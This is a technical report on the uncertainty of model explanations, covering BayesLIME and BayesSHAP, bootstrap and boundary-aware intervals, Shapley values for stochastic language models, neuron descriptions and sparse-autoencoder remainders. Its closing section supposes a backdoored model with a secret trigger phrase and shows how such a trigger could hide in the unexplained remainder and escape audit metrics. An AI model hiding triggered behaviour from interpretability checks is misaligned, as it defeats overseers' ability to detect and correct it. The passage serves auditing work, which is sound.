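KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, minimizes the same expression with different weights, chosen to make the coefficients equal to Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. With d features, of which |z| are present, the weight is (d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|)], where C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| features out of d. The weight is infinite when no feature or every feature is present, so the linear model must match the classifier exactly in those two cases.

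A deterministic classifier can output a probability without having any randomness of its own. It returns the same 70% every time it receives the same application. But LIME and KernelSHAP usually pick their perturbations at random, so two explanations of the same output can differ. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) show this in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* for a defendant in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. LIME gave contradictory feature importances with 100 perturbations and with 2,000. They propose putting error bars on the coefficients.

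### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack and colleagues treat the classifier's output y on a perturbation z as a linear formula plus an error:

y = φ·z + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

φ | σ² ~ N(0, σ²I)

σ² ~ Inv-χ²(n₀, σ₀²)

The first line allows larger errors on perturbations that are further from the original. The other two are priors, which express beliefs held before any queries. The prior on the coefficients is centered on zero, and its spread depends on the size of the errors. The prior on σ² carries about as much weight as n₀ earlier observations with variance σ₀². Slack and colleagues set both n₀ and σ₀² to one millionth, so the data determine σ² almost entirely.

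After N perturbations, let Z be the matrix that lists them, Y the classifier's outputs and W the diagonal matrix of weights. The updated beliefs, or posterior, have a closed form:

φ | σ², Z, Y ~ N(φ̂, σ²V), where V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀWY

σ² | Z, Y ~ Inv-χ²(n₀ + N, (n₀σ₀² + Ns²)/(n₀ + N))

Here s² is the weighted average squared residual, plus a small term from the prior. The method is called BayesLIME when it uses LIME's weights and BayesSHAP when it uses KernelSHAP's. The central estimate φ̂ is the one LIME or KernelSHAP would give for the same perturbations, so the Bayesian version only adds error bars.

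The method produces two measures of uncertainty. Feature-importance uncertainty is a 95% credible interval for each coefficient, a range that contains the coefficient with 95% probability if the assumptions hold. Error uncertainty is the posterior distribution of ε, a bell-shaped curve around zero with a spread of about s, the typical error. Slack and colleagues summarize it by the curve's height at zero, P(ε = 0), which is higher when the line fits better. This height is a probability density, so it can exceed 1, and it is about 1.6 when s is 0.25.

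If each feature is present in half of the perturbations, the posterior variance of a coefficient is roughly 4s²/(π̄N), where π̄ is the average weight. Slack and colleagues rearrange this formula to estimate how many more perturbations an explanation needs before its intervals are as narrow as the user wants. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 perturbations at the stricter settings, and the resulting interval widths were close to those requested.

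The paper also proposes focused sampling, which favors perturbations where the surrogate's prediction has high variance, (zᵀVz + 1)s². Since s² is the same for every z, the method picks perturbations unlike those it has already tried, rather than ones where the line fits badly. On photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling stabilized within a couple of hundred queries, while random sampling took more than 1,000.

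### What the experiments measured

In the experiments, the models to be explained were random forests for COMPAS (6,172 defendants) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications), and neural networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and four classes of photographs from ImageNet.

To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 perturbations and counted how often they contained the "true" importance, which was the coefficient of a line fitted to 10,000 perturbations. The share should be 95%. Depending on the dataset, it was between 91.4% and 97.2% for BayesLIME and between 87.9% and 98.4% for BayesSHAP. The test therefore shows that a small sample gives a reliable range for what a large sample would give, but not that the line describes the network well.

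Another experiment measured stability, meaning how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were on average 53% more stable than LIME and KernelSHAP, and the gain was statistically significant in every case except BayesSHAP on German Credit. Only the Bayesian versions used focused sampling in this comparison. Both versions give the same coefficients for the same perturbations, so the gain must come from the choice of perturbations, not the error bars.

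In the user study, 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science guessed digits after the experimenters hid the parts with the highest importance in an explanation. A better explanation should make guessing harder. For each of 15 images, the experimenters generated explanations with different numbers of perturbations and picked one, using P(ε = 0) for BayesLIME and goodness of fit for LIME. People guessed wrong 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME and 25.7% with LIME (p = 0.028). This supports P(ε = 0) as a way to choose between explanations. The participants didn't have to interpret an interval, so the study provides little evidence on whether people draw the right conclusions from one.

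### What remains with unlimited queries

According to Proposition 3.2 of the paper, the estimate of φ converges to "the true feature importance scores" and its uncertainty goes to zero as the number of perturbations goes to infinity. In the same limit, the uncertainty of ε converges to the bias of the linear model.

The entries of V shrink in proportion to 1/N, so the intervals for φ narrow as N grows. To prove that they converge to the right value, Slack and colleagues write the outputs as Y = Zφ* + ε, where φ* is the coefficient vector of the best-fitting line and ε averages to zero, so the error term drops out. This φ* exists for any classifier, however far from linear. For ε, they note that s² approaches the squared bias of the line.

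In this report's terms, the interval around φ measures estimation error. When the classifier is deterministic, ε measures misspecification and equals f(z) − φ*·z, a fixed function of the perturbation that looks random only because the perturbations are random. Slack and colleagues describe ε as a mismatch between the explanation and the classifier, and warn that a line may not capture a strongly curved boundary. But they write ε as Gaussian noise in the formula, so a reader of the formula alone could mistake it for the classifier's own randomness.

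Misspecification widens the interval around φ because s² appears in φ's variance. But s² is divided by N, so running more queries can make the effect as small as desired. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) presents EAGLE, a newer method that chooses perturbations more efficiently and gets tighter 90% intervals than BayesLIME on German Credit and on an income dataset. The paper interprets narrow intervals as a sign that the method has confidently separated important features from unimportant ones. Narrow intervals show only that the coefficients are precise, and the linear surrogate may still fit the network poorly.

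### The product and the noisy line

A linear surrogate can have residual variance even when the model it explains has no randomness. For example, a deterministic model might take two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and return their product z₁z₂. The best-fitting line is −0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂. It predicts −0.25 when both features are absent, 0.25 when one is present and 0.75 when both are. The true outputs are 0, 0 and 1, so the line is off by 0.25 in every case and the residual variance is 0.25² = 0.0625.

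A second model returns the same line plus or minus 0.25, on the toss of a fair coin. Its residual variance is also 0.0625.

| | Product model | Noisy line |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature | 0 | −0.5 or 0 |
| Output with one feature | 0 | 0 or 0.5 |
| Output with both features | 1 | 0.5 or 1 |
| Best slope for each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Residual variance | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 95% interval for a slope, 1,000 perturbations | 0.5 ± 0.03 | 0.5 ± 0.03 |
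| Variance between runs on the same input | 0 | 0.0625 |

BayesLIME with equal weights and an intercept gives the same results for both models, apart from sampling error. The variance of each slope is about 4 × 0.0625/1,000 = 0.00025, which gives the interval in the table. With 100,000 perturbations, the interval would be a tenth as wide, but P(ε = 0) would still be about 1.6 for both models.

Querying each model twice on the same input distinguishes them. The product model always returns the same output, while the noisy line's output changes half of the time. The lack-of-fit test relies on this comparison. With only four possible inputs, 1,000 perturbations contain hundreds of repeats, so an analyst could run the test on the data already collected. The 20 image patches that Slack and colleagues used have about a million combinations, so 1,000 random perturbations will probably contain no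 repeats, and the analyst has to add them deliberately.

The mistake matters if the output is, for example, a score for some dangerous action. In the linear surrogate, adding one feature alone raises the score from −0.25 to 0.25, and removing one feature when both are present lowers it from 0.75 to 0.25. An auditor who took the residuals for noise would expect each feature to carry some risk by itself. In the product model, neither feature has any effect alone, and removing either one eliminates the risk. Adding the term z₁z₂ to the surrogate would bring its error to zero for the product model, but no extra term would help with the noisy line.

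KernelSHAP also gives each feature 0.5 for the product model when both are present. These are the correct Shapley values, because Shapley values divide the output among the features and these two contribute equally. BayesSHAP's interval correctly describes how precisely it has computed that division. The error comes from using the values to predict the model's output. The formula 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ is correct when neither or both features are present, but it is off by 0.5 when only one is.

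### Resampling the data

Other methods don't assume that the errors are independent noise. Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, consider an analyst who has a fixed set of recorded inputs and outputs and can't query the model. They take the recorded points closest to the input of interest, fit a polynomial to a random subset of them, and repeat the fit perhaps 1,000 times with new subsets. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting importances. This is a form of the bootstrap, which estimates how uncertain a result is by recomputing it on resampled data.

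Ahn and colleagues call the results "uncertainty intervals" rather than "confidence intervals" because a local surrogate usually has the wrong form, so the usual guarantee fails. They tested the method on a known function with steep and wavy regions, using the function's own slope as the true importance. This is a harder standard than the best-fitting line. BayesLIME's intervals contained the true slope at most about 80% of the time, unless they were impractically wide. The bootstrap intervals' coverage kept rising past that level as they widened. The setting favored the bootstrap, since BayesLIME was designed for analysts who can query the model freely. However, Ahn and colleagues did let BayesLIME fit polynomials too.

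The bootstrap can't detect an error that all the subsets share. For example, any large subset of data from the product model gives slopes near 0.5. Ahn and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which a line is fitted to a sine wave. The line follows a short stretch of the wave well, but as the stretch grows to cover several periods, the best line becomes horizontal in every subset. The interval therefore narrows around zero as the fit gets worse. Its width also depends on the size of the subsets, because larger ones overlap more and give more similar results. Without knowing the true slopes, the analyst can't tell how often the intervals are right.

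### Agreement about rankings

In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) test only whether repeated LIME explanations put the features in the same order. They fit, for example, 100 surrogates for one image and rank its patches by their coefficients in each surrogate. Each patch gets a consensus score that is close to 1 if its rank is consistent across surrogates, around 0.5 if its ranks are spread evenly, and near 0 if they are split between the top and the bottom.

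They also add the predictive uncertainty of the explained model. Their image classifier is an ensemble of five neural networks, trained separately from different random starting weights. In one experiment they drew 100 sets of perturbations and averaged the five networks' outputs, so the explanations varied only because of the perturbations. In another they kept one set of perturbations and took each output from a randomly chosen network, so the explanations varied only because the networks differed. The most important patch was the same in both experiments, and so was the least important.

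Whether the second kind of variation is the model's own randomness depends on which system is deployed. A system that picked one of the five networks at random for each request would give varying answers to identical requests, but a single network, or the average of the five, would not. In those two cases, the disagreement among the five networks reflects how much the result of training depends on chance, and running the deployed system repeatedly would never reveal it.

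Using more perturbations per surrogate increased the agreement between surrogates, while using more surrogates only made the measurement of agreement more reliable. Low agreement can also mean that two features are equally important. In the product example, both slopes are 0.5, so the features' order depends on sampling error and would still vary between surrogates however precisely the slopes were estimated.

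Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, suggest that, at a minimum, an explanation's uncertainty should rise when a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones or the network is trained on shuffled labels. On a dataset of California house prices, only ensembles passed both checks consistently, including with LIME explanations. With one alternative, uncertainty fell as more of the weights were randomized. The checks suit uncertainty about what training has produced, but they are less suitable for a surrogate's ignorance, because a network with random weights is still a fixed function that a simple surrogate might describe well.

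### Explanations near a complicated boundary

*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem. A classifier may give two patients with almost the same cholesterol and sodium intake the same diagnosis for different reasons if the boundary between the classes is jagged nearby. A doctor then learns little about one patient from a precise explanation of the other's diagnosis.

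Hill and colleagues' method, GPEC, fits a Gaussian process to explanations that another method has already produced for many inputs. It uses the variance formula from stochastic kriging, with explanations in place of average outputs. The noise term represents the explainer's sampling error, which they take from BayesSHAP's intervals or estimate by explaining the same input several times. These repeated explanations vary even when the classifier is deterministic and repeated queries return the same output, because the explainer draws new perturbations each time.

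GPEC bases the covariance between two inputs on the shape of the decision boundary near them. It samples points on the boundary and measures the distance between them along the boundary. A path along a winding boundary is longer than the straight line between its ends, and longer paths mean lower covariance. GPEC then averages over boundary points, giving the most weight to those close to the two inputs. Where the boundary is complicated, nearby explanations have less influence on the estimate, so the uncertainty is higher.

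GPEC's uncertainty was highest in the middle of an artificial boundary, where the boundary oscillates rapidly, while BayesLIME's and BayesSHAP's was nearly uniform. When Hill and colleagues simplified classifiers step by step, GPEC's average uncertainty on German Credit fell from 2.665 to 0.250, BayesLIME's fell from 0.085 to 0.045 and BayesSHAP's hardly changed. The contrast was weaker for images. On MNIST, BayesLIME's uncertainty fell from 2.452 to 0.737 as the network became simpler, about as steeply as GPEC's. GPEC doesn't check whether any of the explanations match the classifier, so its estimate is best read as a warning about complicated regions.

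None of these methods is designed to run the model twice on the same input. For a deterministic network, all the uncertainty they measure is the surrogate's ignorance.

| Result | What an auditor may infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow BayesLIME or BayesSHAP interval | More perturbations would barely change the coefficient | Whether the network behaves like the line |
| Small error ε | The line predicts the network well on perturbations of this kind | How it does on other kinds of input |
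| Large error ε | The line misses something, or the network is random | Which of the two it is |
| Narrow bootstrap interval | Leaving out some of the data barely changes the coefficient | Errors that every subset shares |
| High ordinal consensus | The ranking survives new perturbations and, with an ensemble, retraining | Whether the surrogates fit |
| Low GPEC uncertainty | The boundary is simple here, and there are explained inputs nearby | Whether those explanations are accurate |

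### When the explained model answers at random

A language model that samples its tokens can give two different answers to the same perturbed prompt. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) work out which of the Shapley value's guarantees still hold when this happens. In their test, they give GPT-4.1 mini a list of a patient's symptoms and ask for the likely disease. Each symptom is a feature, and a subset's payoff is the similarity between the model's answer to that subset and its answer to the full list.

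The paper considers three guarantees. Efficiency means that the importances add up to the payoff with all features minus the payoff with none. Symmetry means that two features with equal contributions get equal importances. The null-player property means that a feature that never changes the payoff gets zero importance.

Efficiency depends on a cancellation. Write h(1) for the payoff with only feature 1, h(12) for the payoff with both features, and h(0) for the payoff with neither. The Shapley values for two features are:

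φ₁ = ½[h(1) − h(0)] + ½[h(12) − h(2)]

φ₂ = ½[h(2) − h(0)] + ½[h(12) − h(1)]

In the sum, h(1) and h(2) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave h(12) − h(0). If the model generates a new answer for each term, the two values of h(1) may differ and fail to cancel. When h(1), the payoff for feature 1 alone, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, this mismatch by itself makes the total wrong by 0.5 in half of all cases.

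Naudot and colleagues compare this version with three others. One stores the answer to each subset and reuses it. Another uses only subsets within a window that slides along the list of features. The third removes one feature at a time from the full prompt.

| Version | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer every time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
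| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Remove one feature | No | Yes | Yes |

The guarantees in the last two columns apply only if the observed payoffs are equal, as Naudot and colleagues point out, and with random answers they rarely will be. Suppose neither of two features has any effect and every payoff is 0 or 1 with even odds. The computed φ₁ then has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a useless feature will often appear to matter. Storing the answers makes the sums add up, but it does so by freezing one random set of answers, so a useless feature can still appear to matter. Naudot and colleagues also warn that storing them may lead users to think the model is less random than it is.

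They judged each faster version by how closely it matched the version with new answers every time. The version with stored answers matched it most consistently across different numbers of symptoms. But the benchmark's results change from one run to the next, so a fair ceiling for the comparison would be how closely two of its runs match each other.

Averaging several answers for each subset reduces the noise, but the sums add up exactly only if the program stores each average and reuses it. If it draws new answers whenever a subset comes up, the averages differ slightly and efficiency still fails. *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions* (Heese, Mücke and colleagues, 2023) provides the theory by defining importance as an expected value, which keeps all the usual properties. Averaging n answers per subset takes n·2ᴺ evaluations for N features, so ten features with 100 answers per subset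 require 102,400 calls to the model.

Heese and colleagues' variance formula has one term for the noise and another for how much a feature's contribution depends on which other features are present. They call the second term intrinsic uncertainty, a name that Ankenman and colleagues gave to the simulation's noise. In the product model, the first feature contributes 1 if the second is present and 0 if not, so its contribution has a variance of 0.25 even though nothing in the model is random. The second term is useful because it shows that a single importance score per feature leaves out an interaction.

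Error bars on Shapley values can thus describe very different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists as an open question whether an explanation should be a probability distribution at all, and what that distribution would mean. *Explaining the Uncertain* (Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic, 2023) derives "stochastic Shapley values" for Gaussian processes, where efficiency holds as an equality between random quantities. Their randomness represents the Gaussian process's uncertainty about the function it has learned, which more training data would reduce. In one application in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), the randomness comes from the choice of an input and its label, so the variation is between inputs. In llmSHAP, it comes from the language model's sampling.

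*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test for whether a part of the prompt matters at all. The auditor collects k answers to the original prompt and k to a version with that part altered. The test compares how similar the original answers are to each other with how similar they are to the altered prompt's answers. It then repeatedly shuffles all 2k answers into two random groups and counts how often these groups differ as much as the real ones. If they rarely do, the alteration had an effect beyond the model's own randomness. If they often do, the alteration may still have had an effect, because the test can miss differences that the similarity measure ignores or that are too small to detect with k answers per prompt.

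The auditor can also use the same repeated answers to estimate feature importances. If the auditor keeps several answers for each subset of features, their averages give the Shapley values, and a lack-of-fit test can separate the model's own randomness from error caused by a misspecified linear formula.

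## Predicted neuron activations and reconstruction errors

A language model's forward pass is deterministic apart from rounding, even when its answers vary. A neuron is one unit in that calculation. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes it as taking in the network's internal state at one position of the text, applying its weights and a nonlinear function, and outputting one number, its activation. So for a fixed text, that number is the same on every run. If the model writes the text itself, the activations vary between runs only because the text does.

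So if an explanation gives only a probability that a neuron will be active, all of the uncertainty is the explanation's ignorance.

### Scoring a description by simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used short written descriptions as surrogates for neurons. The method uses three language models, as described in Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*. The subject model, GPT-2 XL, contains the neuron. The explainer, GPT-4, receives passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes a description of what makes the neuron activate strongly. The simulator receives the description and a passage without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.

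Because the simulator is a language model, it produces a probability for each of the eleven levels. The mean of this distribution is the predicted activation, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Suppose the simulator assigns equal probability to levels 0 and 10 at some token. The neuron either always fires there on this text or never does, so the even odds reflect a description too vague to determine which, not a neuron that fires half the time. The score depends on the mean of the prediction and ignores its spread, so a simulator that put all its probability on level 5 would get the same score.

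OpenAI released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of them, about 0.33%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose with more capable explainers, but GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than people's. The method also worked less well on larger subject models.

### What a score of 0.8 leaves out

Let y be the true activation, s the simulated one and r their correlation. The best straight-line prediction of y from s is a + bs, and its errors have this variance:

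Var(y − a − bs) = (1 − r²) Var(y)

At r = 0.8, the errors have 36% of the original variance and 60% of the original standard deviation. At r = 0.5, they have 75% of the original variance. The formula assumes a line fitted after the predictions are made, so a simulator whose predictions are all double the correct values gets the same score as one with the right scale.

The missing 36% can take very different forms. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that responds to mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles. Suppose it always fires at the same strength and is otherwise silent, and its description mentions only Socrates. If firings are rare and a share m of them comes from Los Angeles, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is close to √(1 − m). A description that misses 36% of the firings therefore still scores about 0.8, and one that misses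 1% scores about 0.995.

Another neuron might fire only for Socrates, but with a strength that depends on something its description omits, and that description could also score 0.8. An auditor who treats the unexplained 36% of the variance as noise would be wrong about both neurons, but only the first has a trigger the auditor doesn't know about.

A test can reveal the second trigger only if its texts include that trigger. Zhang and Wang point out that if the two triggers together appear in 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of text may contain neither. Testing only on the texts with the highest activations may miss a trigger that produces slightly weaker activations. A neuron with mixed responses can also score highly. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, gives the example of a neuron in a small Gemma model that scored 0.93 on an automated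 test of its description, although it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring descriptions might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they only describe a correlation. It also noted that the descriptions don't cover a neuron's effects on the rest of the network.

### Neuron descriptions in 2026

Researchers still use simulation, often to choose between descriptions. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) relies on a system from the research organization Transluce, which generates several candidate descriptions for each neuron and keeps the one whose simulated activations are most accurate. The system also groups neurons that fire together and gives each group a title, but it doesn't test the titles against any activations.

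Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, wrote a separate description for each kind of text that activates a neuron, then repeatedly revised it based on its score. In three open models, they found between two and six kinds per neuron on average. The revisions raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer. Even a correlation of 0.66 leaves 56% of the variance unexplained. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because each description has to account for only one kind of text.

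In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started the 2023 project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata treats positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The 2023 project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

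The two percentages measure different things, and Cammarata says that the newer one depends on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as "one thing". But one of the examples shows how apparent randomness can disappear with a better description of the input. A neuron for the *Titanic* also seemed to fire in unrelated places. In many of them, the next word turned out to be "boat". The analysis tool had missed this pattern because it looked only at the preceding text.

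A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of a layer. Given an AI-written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. For a neuron that rarely fires, that accuracy can still produce mostly false positives. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions and the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, the neuron will fire in only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out.

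Tigges and colleagues also tested whether simulated activations could replace a neuron's real ones. They switched the neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put simulated activations in its place. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The test improves on correlation because it gives more weight to errors that affect the output, but it covers only strong activations, roughly those in the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range.

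Tigges and colleagues justify leaving out the weak activations by their small effect on the model's average loss, its logarithmic score for predicting the next token. Setting the weakest 92.2% to zero on each token raised this loss by only 2.9%. The average doesn't show how the increase is spread across tokens. It could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from the loss nearly quadrupling on 1% of tokens.

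The figure also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply doesn't test Cammarata's 90% claim, but inneratom-ai plans to test it next. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), focuses on the choice of test data. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behavior in new situations, and accuracy on ordinary text is weak evidence about those situations.

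Some of a neuron's firings seem unrelated until researchers look at how the neuron affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in text about the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

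Activations can also look like noise when all their variation comes from differences between texts. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded activations on texts with known topics, such as business or sports news. Within a topic, the activations of almost every unit in a Llama model roughly followed a bell curve, so a surrogate given only the topic could describe them well as a mean plus Gaussian noise. Haider and colleagues found that a text's position on the curve was related to its content. For one unit associated with technology news, texts near the middle were about topics such as microprocessors, while those near the upper end also involved business, such as subscription plans.

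### Sparse autoencoders and their remainder

The poor scores of 2023 encouraged researchers to look for better units than neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted interpretable features from a small language model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a few features. Arora, Wu and colleagues have since found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons can be as sparse a basis as these features, but sparse autoencoders remain widely used.

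Let x be the list of activations at one point in the network, which may contain several thousand numbers. The autoencoder computes feature strengths f, a reconstruction x̂ and a remainder e:

f = σ(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

e = x − x̂

The function σ sets most feature strengths to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b and c to make the squared length of e small while keeping few features active. A typical autoencoder might have 16,000 features, with about 60 active on any token. Researchers write descriptions of the features, so their explanation covers x̂, but the network runs on x.

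Some researchers have suspected that part of e is noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports a finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that the error falls as autoencoders grow but seems to level off above zero. Gao and colleagues speculated that the activations contain a component with denser structure than the features, such as Gaussian noise. Even such a component would not be the network's own randomness.

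### Replacing the remainder with a random vector

If the remainder were like noise, replacing the activation x with the reconstruction x̂ should change the network's output about as much as replacing x with a random point at the same distance from it. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 on GPT-2 small, using about 2 million tokens of text. The reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by the divergence between the original and new probabilities. Gurnee concluded that the autoencoder's errors were systematic and called them pathological.

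In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison and got the same result, but questioned Gurnee's choice of random vectors. Those vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the later layers respond to only a tenth of the directions, then on average nine tenths of such a vector's squared length has no effect. Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two other activations, or between two artificial ones with the same pattern of variation as real activations, and scaled it to the length of the reconstruction error.

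With these baselines, most of the gap disappeared. In the sixth layer, the remainder and the artificial differences had nearly the same effect, though their effects matched less closely in some other layers. An earlier correction had used the difference between another activation and the original one. Lee and Heimersheim showed that this overstates the effect of a random change, because adding this difference partly erases the original activation.

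The correction undermines the claim that the remainder is unusually harmful, but it doesn't show that the remainder is noise. The test compares only average effects over 2 million tokens. A remainder that contained the same important information whenever a certain phrase appeared could have the same average effect as a random vector. Gurnee's results also varied widely between tokens, with many reconstructions close to the random baseline and others much worse.

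The remainder's length isn't a good guide to its effect either. Lee and Heimersheim also examined "end-to-end" autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the model's output rather than its activations. These tend to leave a larger remainder but change the output less.

### Predicting the remainder

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the remainder is predictable from the activation. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several layers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitted linear formulas to 150,000 of them and tested the formulas on the rest. The formulas explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the remainder's squared length. They explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the remainder itself, including its direction, and typically about half.

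Some of this predictability is automatic, because the remainder is part of the activation that predicts it. Suppose each number in x is a signal plus independent noise, with the noise making up a quarter of the variance, and the autoencoder recovers the signal perfectly. The remainder is then pure noise, yet a linear formula based on x would explain 25% of its variance. In this example, the formula would explain 50% only if noise made up half of the activation's variance. Engels and colleagues also found that the formula did more than correct for reconstructions that were about 10% too short.

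They call the part of the error that the formula predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. Anyone with x can compute the whole reconstruction error exactly by running the autoencoder and subtracting its output from x, so the nonlinear part is not random.

The two parts differ in several ways:

| | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| As the autoencoder gets more features | Shrinks | Stays roughly constant in middle layers |
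| Variance left by a new autoencoder trained on it | 54% | 59% |
| Interpretability of the new features | About 5 points higher | Lower |
| Effect on the network's loss | Roughly in proportion to its size | Roughly in proportion to its size |

Engels and colleagues infer that the linear error contains features that a larger autoencoder would learn, while the nonlinear error mostly does not. The journal version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes that the autoencoder also creates some error of its own, called "introduced error". A better procedure for choosing feature strengths reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. If the nonlinear error stays constant in still larger autoencoders, it is misspecification, and adding features won't remove it.

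The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against ignoring the remainder. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the remainder back to the reconstruction, the network's predictions improved about as much as expected from that part's size. They also found that large autoencoders mostly have large errors on the same tokens as small ones, so the errors depend on the text in a consistent way.

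### A small remainder and the wrong features

Even an autoencoder with zero reconstruction error can give a misleading explanation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one line, where infinitely many autoencoders reach zero error with different features. For example, the directions (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995), each with strength 5, add up to exactly the activation (1, 0) because their second coordinates cancel. Neither direction resembles the activation. If a researcher removes one feature to see what it does, the reconstruction becomes (0.5, ±4.975), an error five times the length of the original activation. The network might then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the feature's supposed meaning.

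The features an autoencoder finds can also depend on chance. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, when computing power is limited, reconstruction error can appear to settle before training runs with different random seeds produce the same features. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random, untrained weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Very different sets of features can achieve a low reconstruction error, so a low error is not such a test.

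Zhang and Wang found a related problem in hundreds of autoencoders. The features that account for the most activation were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the others. An average over all features weights them equally, so it can look good even when the features that matter most are poorly understood.

### Harmful behavior in the remainder

Suppose a model behaves normally except when a secret phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in 100 of a million test tokens. An autoencoder leaves 20% of the variance unexplained on ordinary tokens and, in the worst case, all of it on those 100. If the activations are otherwise similar, the overall unexplained variance rises only from 20% to 20.008%. An auditor who treats unexplained variance as noise would see nothing unusual, and the list of features might include none related to the phrase.

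"Loss recovered", a common measure of an autoencoder's effect on the output, can also understate that effect. It compares the loss with reconstructed activations to the loss with the activations removed. If the loss is 3 normally, 12 with the activations removed and 3.5 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder recovers 8.5/9, or 94%. But if the losses use natural logarithms, the remaining increase of 0.5 means the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by about 39%, which is a large change. The average also doesn't show whether the increase falls on tokens where it matters little or on those that determine whether the model refuses a request.

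An auditor can check this by running the model on the prompts of interest, once with the original activations and once with the reconstruction, and comparing the probabilities of the behavior. If the model complies with a harmful request in the original run but refuses with the reconstruction, the remainder contains something that contributes to compliance. The auditor can then restore the remainder at one token at a time to find where it is. Each condition needs only one run, because repeated runs would give the same probabilities apart from rounding. The check covers only prompts that the auditor thinks to try, so it could still miss a secret phrase.

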